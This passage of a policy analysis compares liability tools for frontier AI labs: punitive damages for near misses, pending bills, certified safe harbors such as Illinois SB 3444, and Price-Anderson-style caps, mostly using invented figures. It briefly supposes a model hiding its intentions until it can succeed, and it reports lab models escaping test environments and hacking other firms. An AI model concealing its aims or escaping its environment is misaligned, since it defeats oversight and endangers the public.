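Weil proposes making labs pay before a catastrophe happens, because there might be no court to sue them in afterwards. In Filan's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil argues that people should be able to sue AI companies over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the much worse outcome the lab had risked.

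Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe worth $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but no court will ever collect it. The same release has a 1-in-100 chance of a near miss that does $50 million of damage, so ordinary compensation for the near miss adds only $500,000 to the lab's expected costs. If the court also charged $100 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, the lab's expected costs would rise by another $1 billion. A $200 million precaution would then cost far less than the lab's expected liability.

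The proposal works only if near misses come before serious failures, and a model that hid its intentions until it could succeed might give no warning. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs notes in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that labs' own models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies in 2026. These break-ins weaken the objection somewhat because they show that some failures do give a warning, although the most dangerous kind might not.

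A court would also have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If the court in the example thought the chance was one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $100 billion to $1 billion. Executives who thought the danger was imaginary might expect a jury to agree with them, and so change nothing at their lab. A tax on risky releases would require the same estimate, though it could be charged without a near miss.

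Existing law is another obstacle. Weil (2024) acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short, in part because it requires provable negligence. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court has said that they should rarely reach ten times the victim's compensation. In the example they are 2,000 times as large. The Court based its limit on the Constitution, so a new statute might not lift it.

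The judgment-proof problem also applies here. Few labs could pay $100 billion, and the firm with $1 billion would treat that award like any other that would bankrupt it. Weil's proposal would therefore weigh most on the richest labs unless small ones had to insure against punitive damages too, which would make insurance even more expensive than in the earlier example.

These objections make it unlikely that punitive damages could replace rules that apply before release, but smaller punitive damages could still help. Even $1 billion in punitive damages after a near miss would give a lab a much stronger reason to prevent the next one than $50 million in compensation would.

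### Proposals in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, who oppose most other AI rules, argue that existing liability law would work better than new regulation, Eastland reports. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, agrees that liability has potential but wants to change the law first. If courts require proof of negligence and can't say who is responsible for an agent, the labs may have little to fear from existing law.

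Several drafts would change this. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions, which Hashim and colleagues call ambitious, would cover the hospital's claim, since the lab never meant its agent to break in. It might not apply when a terrorist asks for help with a weapon and gets it, because the user intended that result. The sponsors' announcement stresses civil penalties and emergency powers rather than lawsuits, and the Act would let states adopt stronger protections.

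On October 7, 2026, Representative Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier lawsuits would address the problem of proof but not a developer's inability to pay, so they would mainly affect companies that can pay damages.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy might have more effect on small firms. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally as well as civilly liable for hacking incidents. Shavell includes criminal penalties among his remedies because prison can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages. But prison is a severe punishment for an accident, and the threat of it might discourage careful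 people from starting a company.

*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill with a duty of care that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in court. The duty resembles the standard of care in negligence, so a lab that met it might owe nothing for a catastrophe that happened anyway. As of September 2026, the negotiators had published no text, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach or only the government could act. The bill would also override state AI laws. If those included state liability rules, victims could have weaker claims than they do now.

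The duty would fall on the leading labs. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a broader draft from March, which would require developers and deployers in general to prevent foreseeable harm. That version would also cover small firms, but a duty of care has little effect on a firm that expects to go bankrupt if it breaches that duty.

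Liability binds a leading lab moderately, and strict liability binds it more than negligence does, because a rich lab can't avoid damages it has the money to pay. Liability binds the lab much less when victims can't trace the harm to it or when the harm exceeds its wealth.

Liability alone does little to protect a leading lab from competitors. It may favor small rivals, because they can cause more harm than they could pay for. Compulsory insurance for the full harm would reverse this and strongly protect the leading lab, since newcomers would have to pay for risks they can now leave to their victims.

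## What happens when certified compliance protects a lab from lawsuits?

A lab that worries about paying damages can take more care, or it can ask legislators to protect it from lawsuits. A safe harbor gives that protection to a company that meets stated conditions. For an AI lab, the condition might be holding a certificate from an approved inspector, or only publishing a safety plan on its website.

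### Four degrees of protection

Suppose a criminal tricks a lab's model into helping to make a poison gas and releases it in a train station, seriously injuring 120 people. The lab held a safety certificate. But two weeks earlier one of its engineers had reported the gap in the safeguards that the criminal used, and careful developers fix such gaps within days. The victims sue for negligence, and the result depends on what the law says about the certificate:

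| Legal effect of the certificate | What happens in court | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of care | The jury weighs the certificate against the engineer's warning | The victims could well win |
| Presumption of care | The jury must assume the lab was careful unless the victims prove otherwise | The victims could still win by producing the warning |
| Defense to some claims | The lab defeats claims of a protected kind, such as those over misuse by a criminal | The victims lose unless an exception applies |
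| Immunity | The judge dismisses the case | The victims lose, however careless the lab was |

A presumption of care protects a lab less than one might expect, because victims who sue for negligence already have to prove that the lab was careless. It mainly helps a lab when there is little evidence. Under strict liability it would not help, because a lab is liable even if it was careful.

The two stronger forms can also limit what victims find out. The engineer's warning is in the lab's files, and victims usually see such files only after a judge lets their case proceed. If the judge dismisses the case at the start, nobody outside the lab may ever learn of the warning. An exception for reckless conduct doesn't fully solve this, because victims would have to plausibly allege recklessness before seeing the best evidence of it.

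### Ball's plan for certified labs

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a safe harbor. It proposes that a government commission license private certifiers. A developer could choose to apply for certification, and would then be checked against the certifier's published safety and security standards and audited every year. In return, nobody could sue the developer for injury or damage resulting from other people's misuse of its models.

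The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the certifier could withdraw it from a developer that broke the standards. A lab would also remain liable if a model escaped during internal use and harmed outsiders. So in the train-station case, the victims would have to show that ignoring the engineer for two weeks was much worse than ordinary carelessness. If the lab's own agent had escaped and released the gas, they could sue as usual.

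California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers, and developers they certified would have gained protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. But a state can offer only limited certainty, because someone hurt elsewhere may be able to sue under another state's law, which is why Ball would prefer a federal version.

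Ball argues that AI is becoming as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity, and that a phone company doesn't pay when somebody uses its lines for fraud. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. The AI agent Manus, for instance, came from a Chinese start-up and used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Ball thinks Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue over Manus, even if it was hardly to blame. He worries that one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months.

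The comparison with telephones is fairly weak, because a lab can screen conversations for dangerous requests, while a phone company doesn't listen to its customers' calls. Ball lists such monitoring among the safeguards developers might adopt. A model may also supply knowledge the criminal lacked.

Ball has a better point about the cost of lawsuits. Only about half of the money awarded in such cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, and his plan doesn't include one. The people at the train station would get nothing from the lab unless they proved gross negligence or worse.

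Rogers's study of medical devices is evidence against shielding certified labs from lawsuits, since serious adverse events fell after some manufacturers lost a similar defense. But a good AI certifier might know better than a jury which precautions are necessary.

Ball was a fellow at Fathom, among other organizations, when he wrote the plan. OpenAI hired him in June 2026, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*

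### Certifiers with only a few clients

The idea of competing certifiers predates Ball's plan. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed that governments set the goals of regulation and let private regulators compete to meet them. They thought this market would attract money and technical talent that governments lack. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic.

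In their version, the law would force every company to hire a private regulator, so companies wouldn't need a reward for joining. Ball's scheme is voluntary, and he offers protection from lawsuits to persuade labs to take part. A legislature can therefore require private inspectors without giving up victims' claims. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have made verifiers compulsory for the largest labs.

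Clark and Hadfield admit that such a market would struggle if only two or three companies needed regulating. Frontier AI is close to that. If five labs were the only clients, a certifier that failed one of them could lose a fifth of the market, and the others might leave for fear of failing too.

Labs would also have a strong financial reason to look for a lenient certifier. In the earlier liability example, a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $30 million precaution would have halved that chance. Suppose a certificate costs $20 million a year and protects its holder from every claim over this harm. These figures are invented too:

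| Expected yearly cost | Leading lab | Firm with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate, under strict liability | $80 million | $10 million |
| No certificate, under negligence | $30 million | $10 million |
| Certificate that requires the precaution | $50 million | $50 million |
| Certificate that doesn't require it | $20 million | $20 million |

The leading lab saves $30 million by choosing the lenient certifier over the strict one, but the choice adds $50 million in expected harm to the public.

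Under negligence, a lab that takes the precaution has little reason to buy the strict certificate, because it already owes nothing if courts judge it correctly. The certificate would be worth its $20 million fee only if the lab expected courts to wrongly find it careless at least 40% of the time. A voluntary scheme would therefore appeal to labs that badly distrust juries and to labs that hope for an easy inspection, and officials might find it hard to tell them apart.

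Ball's main safeguard is that the government could revoke a certifier's license, which would end the legal protection of all its clients. A careful lab would have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax, because a disaster at another client could end the careful lab's protection too. This might work reasonably well if the labs were spread among several certifiers. If they all used the same one, revoking its license would expose the whole industry to lawsuits, so officials might hesitate to do it.

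The threat also depends on officials noticing the problem in time, as it does with the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Clark and Hadfield cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX to show the limits of mixed public and private regulation. In both cases, the public learned how weak the checks had been only after the damage was done. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in British legal services.

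Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge certifiers by how many incidents their clients cause. That would work for common harms such as fraud. But if a lenient certifier's clients together had a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, officials might wait a century for the first one.

Someone other than the lab could choose the certifier. That would remove much of the pressure to be lenient, but also the competition that Ball wants. Another option is to weaken the protection. Ball would accept a version in which full protection applied only to smaller accidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Above that level, the lab would get only a presumption of care, or no protection. It would then risk its own money in the worst cases, which would give it a reason to want a competent certifier.

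### Illinois SB 3444

An Illinois bill would have done the opposite, protecting labs only in the worst cases. Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill, SB 3444, on February 4, 2026. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have exempted a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if it met certain conditions.

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

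To qualify for protection, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. No outsider has to check either document.

The lab in the train-station case would have owed its 120 victims nothing for ordinary carelessness. If the gas had injured only 90 people, they could have sued as usual.

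The conditions were easy to meet:

- The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact it.
- A developer that foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated didn't need to publish the documents for the new one.
- Compliance with another state's substantially similar framework counted as compliance in Illinois, so a lab that followed California's SB 53 would probably have qualified without doing anything new.
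- The duty to follow the protocol covered only the period before release. A lab that later stopped watching for misuse could have kept its protection unless a court found that reckless.

The bill didn't require anyone to publish a protocol. A developer that ignored it would simply have remained open to lawsuits.

OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444 in April. PPC Land, a marketing news site, described this as a shift from mostly opposing restrictive bills to backing a permissive one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have protected Anthropic too. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called the protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass.

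In May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the safe harbor. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in testimony to the Illinois Senate, quoted in *It’s just a bill* (Miller, 2026). She said OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward common national standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for approval. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said the company's blanket support had been an oversight, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

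That explanation is hard to accept in full, because the safe harbor was almost the whole bill. The bill required a published protocol and report only as conditions for getting it. Some provisions fit OpenAI's stated reason, since the bill recognized agreements with federal agencies and would have lapsed once overlapping federal rules existed. But OpenAI had hired lobbyists in the state capital, and they are unlikely to have missed the safe harbor.

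At about the same time, OpenAI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill that required yearly outside audits. Ann O'Leary, its vice president of global policy, confirmed the endorsement in a statement quoted in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026). Anthropic's lobbyist told a Senate committee that Anthropic supported the bill too. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), published on OpenAI's website, praised the three state laws and listed independent audits among the elements that states should adopt.

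SB 3444 never left committee. Its history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) ends on May 22, when the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6. Zimmermann (2026) noted in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that both labs had endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it.

OpenAI gave up little when it disavowed the safe harbor, because by then the bill was unlikely to pass. Its support for SB 315 is more informative, because that law will make the company pay for audits and leaves victims free to sue.

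### Whether large or small firms gain more

A safe harbor replaces unpredictable damages with a known compliance cost. In the table, the leading lab would pay for a certificate under strict liability because it could otherwise lose $10 billion. The firm with $1 billion wouldn't buy even the lenient certificate, because bankruptcy already limits its losses.

The small firm might have to buy a certificate anyway. Ball expects certification to improve a developer's reputation with corporate customers, especially in regulated industries. If hospitals began to require certified models, the firm would have to pay the $20 million or lose those customers to the leading labs.

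But legal certainty may be worth more to a small firm, because one lawsuit can end it. Suppose that defending a case takes two years and costs $5 million. A leading lab would barely notice, but a start-up with $20 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of a year's revenue even if it won, and investors might withhold more money until the case was over. If a certificate cost $200,000 and stopped such cases early, the start-up would gain far more from it, relative to its size, than the leading lab.

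Open-weight developers could benefit as well. Ball argues that courts would in effect hold them strictly liable, because a closed model can always have stronger safeguards than an open one. He suggests they could have certifiers with their own standards. A safe harbor on those terms would help some of the leading labs' most troublesome competitors stay in business.

Which firms gain more therefore depends mainly on the price of certification and the claims it covers. Small firms gain more if the certificate is cheap and blocks everyday lawsuits, while large labs gain more if it is expensive and covers only catastrophes, because a small firm couldn't pay for a catastrophe anyway.

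SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability only for catastrophes, but the protection was easy to qualify for. The bill set no minimum revenue, so a start-up that had trained a frontier model could have qualified about as easily as OpenAI. However, it applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. A company whose $50 million model fell below both thresholds would have faced ordinary liability for the same disaster, which would have given frontier labs a small advantage over developers of cheaper models.

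A voluntary safe harbor binds a leading lab weakly, because the lab would join only if it expected to gain more from the certificate than it paid. The safe harbor would bind the lab more if someone other than the lab chose the certifier and the lab stayed liable for the worst accidents.

A safe harbor gives a leading lab moderate protection from competitors when certification is expensive, because the richest labs have the most to lose in court and can most easily pay the fee. A cheap certificate gives the lab little protection from competitors, and could help small rivals more if the certificate also blocks everyday lawsuits.

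## What would liability caps and government indemnity do for AI labs?

A legislature can also protect labs after they lose in court. A liability cap limits what a company pays for harm it causes. Indemnity is a promise by another party, here the government, to pay damages the company owes. Proposals to cap or indemnify AI labs' liability usually borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear plants.

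### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear plants at first, because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded with a law that makes each reactor's owner responsible for harm to the public but limits what the industry pays. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for an accident at one reactor:

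| Harm to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500 million | The plant's private insurer |
| From there to about $16.3 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in a shared pool, up to $165.9 million per reactor |
| Above $16.3 billion | Nobody, unless Congress votes the money |

After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Owners pay into the shared pool only after an accident, and no faster than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The private insurance for a site with one reactor cost only about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024 Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors by 40 years, to the end of 2065.

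Victims have no guarantee of compensation above the ceiling. Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the act doesn't say where the money would come from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes a similar system for AI, describes the government as the third layer of nuclear insurance, which makes its backing sound more certain than it is. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. For a similar accident in the US, the ceiling would be $47.8 billion, so victims would depend on Congress for nearly half of their compensation.

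The act does provide government insurance for small reactors (below 100 megawatts). Their owners buy a modest private policy, and the government pays any further damages until the total reaches $560 million.

### What a cap is worth

A cap is a subsidy even if no accident ever happens, because the company no longer has to insure against the largest losses or set money aside for them. If every accident did the same amount of harm, the subsidy would be:

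*yearly chance of an accident × (harm − cap)*

Suppose a lab has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a law caps its liability at $16 billion. The subsidy is 0.1% of the remaining $84 billion, or $84 million a year. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the chance of an accident. If that chance were 0.01%, the subsidy would be only $8.4 million a year. A full estimate would repeat this calculation for accidents of different sizes and add the results.

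Published estimates of the subsidy for nuclear power differ by a factor of about 50. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell extrapolated the price of full cover from the premiums that reactor owners already paid, and estimated a subsidy of up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. The US Energy Information Administration also estimated roughly $30 million, in 1991 dollars, according to Grist. But in 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes found that Dubin and Rothwell had misinterpreted the insurance arrangements, and that correcting the error made their estimates about ten times smaller.

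Heyes later warned readers of the magazine Regulation (2002) not to trust either result, including his own. The method assumes that someone at an insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe and has set the premium to match, but he thinks no one there knows those odds.

The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 *Results and Implications of the Analysis* instead used engineering studies, taking the odds of a severe accident from a study of a Virginia plant and the damage from a model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, paying for full cover would raise the cost of electricity from a new plant by only about 1%.

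Premiums include whatever insurers charge for their own uncertainty, and no insurer covers accidents of the size in question. Engineering studies leave out failures the engineers didn't think of. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes one test of the two approaches. Premiums in 1981 implied that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation, while a government study had estimated once in 20,000. The accident record later supported the insurers' estimate. This is a modest reason to suspect that the low estimates of the subsidy are too low. It is only modest because a damaged core doesn't necessarily do much harm outside the plant.

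The subsidy to an AI lab also depends on how much the lab could pay in damages. A lab that could pay the full $100 billion would save $84 million a year. But a lab with $1 billion would save nothing, because bankruptcy already limits its losses to far less than the cap.

### How the cap affects safety

As in the earlier liability example, suppose a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance of the harm. Without a cap, a lab that could pay the full $100 billion would buy the precaution because it would save $50 million in expected damages. With a $16 billion cap, the lab would save only $8 million, so it wouldn't buy the precaution.

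Heyes found little or no hard evidence on whether the nuclear cap has made plants less safe. Even with the cap, an owner would lose its reactor and its reputation in an accident, and government inspectors can stop it from skimping on safety. These safeguards against carelessness would be weaker for an AI lab. If a terrorist used its model to make a weapon, the lab would still own the model and its data centers, and no American agency inspects labs as closely as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects reactors.

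Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, replies that a lab's liability is already limited to what it can pay. If the law set the cap well above that amount and required insurance up to the cap, more money would be at stake. Trout also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make labs more careful. He thinks it would only make them do less.

The reply works only if labs can buy that much insurance. After talking to insurers for his later article, Trout concluded that a few might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the cover. At those rates, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, at least 27 times what a site with one reactor pays for the same amount. Trout expects the market to fail much beyond $500 million. If it did, a $16 billion cap would only relieve the richest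 labs of their largest losses.

### How the insurance has worked for victims

The best evidence that compulsory insurance helps victims comes from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money available by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to families and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million in private cover available at the time.

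No American accident has exhausted the private layer, so nobody has tested whether the shared pool would pay promptly.

The insurance may also make plants safer, because American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurers, employs its own engineers, inspects plants and charges more for risky ones. Trout reports that the group's ratings correlate with those of government regulators. So the insurers can apparently recognize a dangerous plant, though the correlation doesn't show how many accidents they have prevented.

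With or without a liability cap, an insurance requirement can keep out companies that can't afford the premium. A cap lowers that barrier because companies need less cover.

### Whether operators police one another

A shared pool gives each company a reason to worry about its competitors' mistakes. If one reactor has a severe accident, the owner of every other reactor may owe $165.9 million.

Nuclear operators watch one another closely through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practices. Once, after a utility ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the utility's board and to the government, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

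It is hard to credit the Price-Anderson pool with this, because operators have to join the institute to get cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a separate mutual insurer that pays for damage to the plants themselves. Trout also attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the industry's dependence on public trust, and the constant threat of stricter regulation. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence for industry self-policing in general than for this pool. The evidence for mutual insurers is broader, since most of the best-known cases where insurers reduced harm involved companies that insured one another.

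### Proposals for AI

Trout's 2024 plan is the closest to the nuclear law. Only the frontier developer would be liable for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have, and its liability would be strict. The developer would have to carry insurance, and the law would cap the amount it owed. Making only the developer liable would remove customers' legal reason to prefer a richer supplier.

In his 2025 article, Trout proposes that only the few developers at the frontier would need insurance. Each would need about $2 billion or more of cover for named catastrophes, and couldn't buy it from its own subsidiaries. He would like the labs to form a mutual insurer, with the threat of a compulsory pool run by the insurance industry if they refused. Trout has since joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market but didn't fund the research.

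Other proposals divide the losses differently:

- Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, would use the industry's pool for recurring, smaller losses and have the federal government reinsure the catastrophes. Labs would then have less reason to police one another over the worst risks.
- *Underwriting the Agent Economy* would have the government pay only after private cover ran out, and ask for something in return for the promise.
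- A scheme on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make frontier labs share the damages that one of them couldn't pay. It would increase the money available to victims instead of limiting what the industry owes.

The Trump administration opposes government indemnity. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the labs of seeking a "liability shield" while they warn of a 10% chance of extinction. Bessent called this good business for the labs and bad business for the American people. Eastland reports that in October the White House's AI task force told companies to remedy "any and all harm" from their models.

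### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Far fewer companies could share an AI pool. Five labs would have to contribute $3 billion each to raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. Each lab would bear a fifth of the cost of a rival's disaster, compared with about 1% per reactor, so it would have a much stronger reason to monitor the others. But the labs compete directly, and an inspector from one could learn another's secrets. Equal contributions, which the nuclear law requires, could also bankrupt a newcomer, so an AI pool would probably have to charge by revenue or risk.

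Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base premiums. They had almost no record of nuclear accidents in 1957 either, and seem to have priced that risk fairly well. But reactors change slowly, while labs release new models every few months. Trout accepts that insurers may struggle to tell a careful lab from a careless one, and expects premiums to depend on crude measures such as the size of a lab's operations. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that insurers and labs may not agree on what counts as an AI incident.

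The federal terrorism insurance program offers one way to reduce this uncertainty. Each year, according to AI Frontiers, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers to estimate how much they would lose. The government could do the same for AI disasters.

People can also misuse a model on purpose. Price-Anderson covers sabotage, but far more people can open a chatbot than can get near a reactor. Insurers have a poor record with deliberate attacks. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and afterwards many excluded terrorism or sharply raised their prices. The premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

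The harm from AI may have no plausible upper limit. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out about nuclear power, capping liability doesn't limit the harm. If an AI catastrophe did $10 trillion of damage, a lab that could pay $100 billion would cover 1% of it without a cap and 0.16% with a $16 billion cap. The public would bear nearly all of the loss either way. A cap therefore matters most for disasters that a lab could otherwise pay for, while for much larger ones, only rules that prevent the disaster would help.

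### Entrants or incumbents

The effect on competition depends mainly on who qualifies for the cap and how much insurance they must buy. Suppose a leading lab could pay $100 billion, a newcomer could pay $1 billion, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of causing $100 billion of harm. Under strict liability, with insurance at a fair price, their expected yearly costs would be:

| Illustrative rule | Leading lab | Newcomer |
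|---|---|---|
| No cap, no required insurance | $100 million | $1 million |
| $16 billion cap for all, no required insurance | $16 million | $1 million |
| $16 billion cap for all, everyone insures up to it | $16 million | $16 million |
| No cap, everyone insures in full | $100 million | $100 million |
| Cap for established labs only, everyone insures what it could owe | $16 million | $100 million |
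| Cap for all, newcomers insure $1 billion and the government pays the rest | $16 million | $1 million |

A cap without compulsory insurance helps only the leading lab. If every lab must insure up to the cap, the newcomer pays $15 million more than it would with no insurance requirement, but $84 million less than if it had to insure in full. So a newcomer might reasonably support a cap if Congress had already decided to make insurance compulsory, but otherwise oppose a cap combined with compulsory insurance.

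A liability cap would be worst for newcomers if it covered only established labs. A law might do this by accident. Under Price-Anderson, a reactor stays protected for as long as it operates, even if Congress lets the authority to cover new reactors expire. An AI law with the same design could leave existing labs protected and later entrants fully liable.

Trout expects the largest companies, such as Google and Microsoft, would buy cover from their own insurance subsidiaries if the law allowed it. Smaller labs would then have to find cover in a market with few willing insurers.

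The arrangement in the last row resembles the nuclear law's treatment of small reactors, whose owners don't contribute to the shared pool. It would keep the market open to newcomers and compensate victims, but taxpayers would bear most of the newcomers' risk. A large lab might also move its most dangerous work into a small subsidiary to get the same terms, much as shipping companies split up their fleets after oil-spill liability increased.

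A liability cap binds a leading lab weakly because it removes the largest losses the lab could otherwise have to pay. Strict liability, compulsory insurance and a shared pool could together bind the lab moderately, but only if insurers sold enough cover.

A liability cap with compulsory insurance gives a leading lab moderate protection from competitors, because newcomers must pay to insure against losses they could otherwise avoid through bankruptcy. The protection would be strong if only established labs qualified for the cap, and slight if the government paid for most of the newcomers' insurance.

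## How do size thresholds and preemption of state law change the comparison?

Whether a liability cap helps newcomers depends on which companies qualify for it, and the effects of the other rules also depend on which companies they cover. Illinois's yearly audit requirement would start to protect the leading labs if small rivals also had to pay for audits. A federal law that requires audits but preempts stricter state laws may leave the labs less constrained than before.

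### Compute, revenue and research spending

Most frontier AI laws use training compute as their first test for coverage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that compute is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding, though its training compute almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Models like these also improve with more computing power while answering, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

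Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that crashed, or try a technique that fails. If two states disagree about whether to count the compute used for each of these, the same model could be a frontier model in only one of them.

In 2023 Altman told the Senate that he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a serious drawback, which is that a lab has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under the law.

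They would instead cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Each kind of threshold makes different mistakes when a law uses it alone:

| Threshold | Whom it can miss | Whom it can cover needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers of small models with dangerous abilities | Developers of ordinary models, once computing is cheap |
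| Revenue | A rich lab that hasn't started selling | A large company that does little with AI |
| Research spending | A company that cheaply copies the leaders | A big spender whose models turn out to be harmless |

Under the July FRONTIER Act, only companies that meet all three thresholds face the strictest checks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, would make either revenue or spending enough, so that a lab couldn't avoid those checks just because it has no sales yet.

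Officials could also raise the bill's thresholds but never lower them. If better methods let a developer use 10^25 operations to build a model that used to take 10^26, the new model would be just as dangerous as the older one, but the Commerce Department would have no power to cover it.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies, which they call entity-based regulation, partly because compute is a flawed threshold and partly because some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a lab's secret training method, or an employee might sabotage its security systems. A lab might also own one model that is a skilled agent and a weaker one that knows a lot about pathogens, which could be dangerous only when used together.

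They compare labs to banks, which can suddenly become risky through their own conduct, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A law aimed at companies could also require reports at regular intervals, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

One objection is that a lab could split itself into several companies that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already treat companies under common control as one. They add that officials would probably notice a split, because only a few firms could try it. A draft statute by Ball counts anyone with 25% of a company's voting interests as controlling it.

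This seems a good way to prevent evasion, but a start-up that sold 30% of its voting shares to a technology giant would count as the giant's affiliate and could lose its exemption. The newcomers most likely to challenge the leading labs need billions of dollars, so they are also the most likely to have such a backer.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well behind the frontier. They reply that the leaders would still need special rules, but admit they have no very good answer for everyone else. That is a large gap in their argument, since the best open-weight model is only about three months behind the frontier. A high spending threshold is a very good way to bind the leading labs without shielding them, but it works only if the most dangerous models come from the biggest spenders.

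### The step at $500 million

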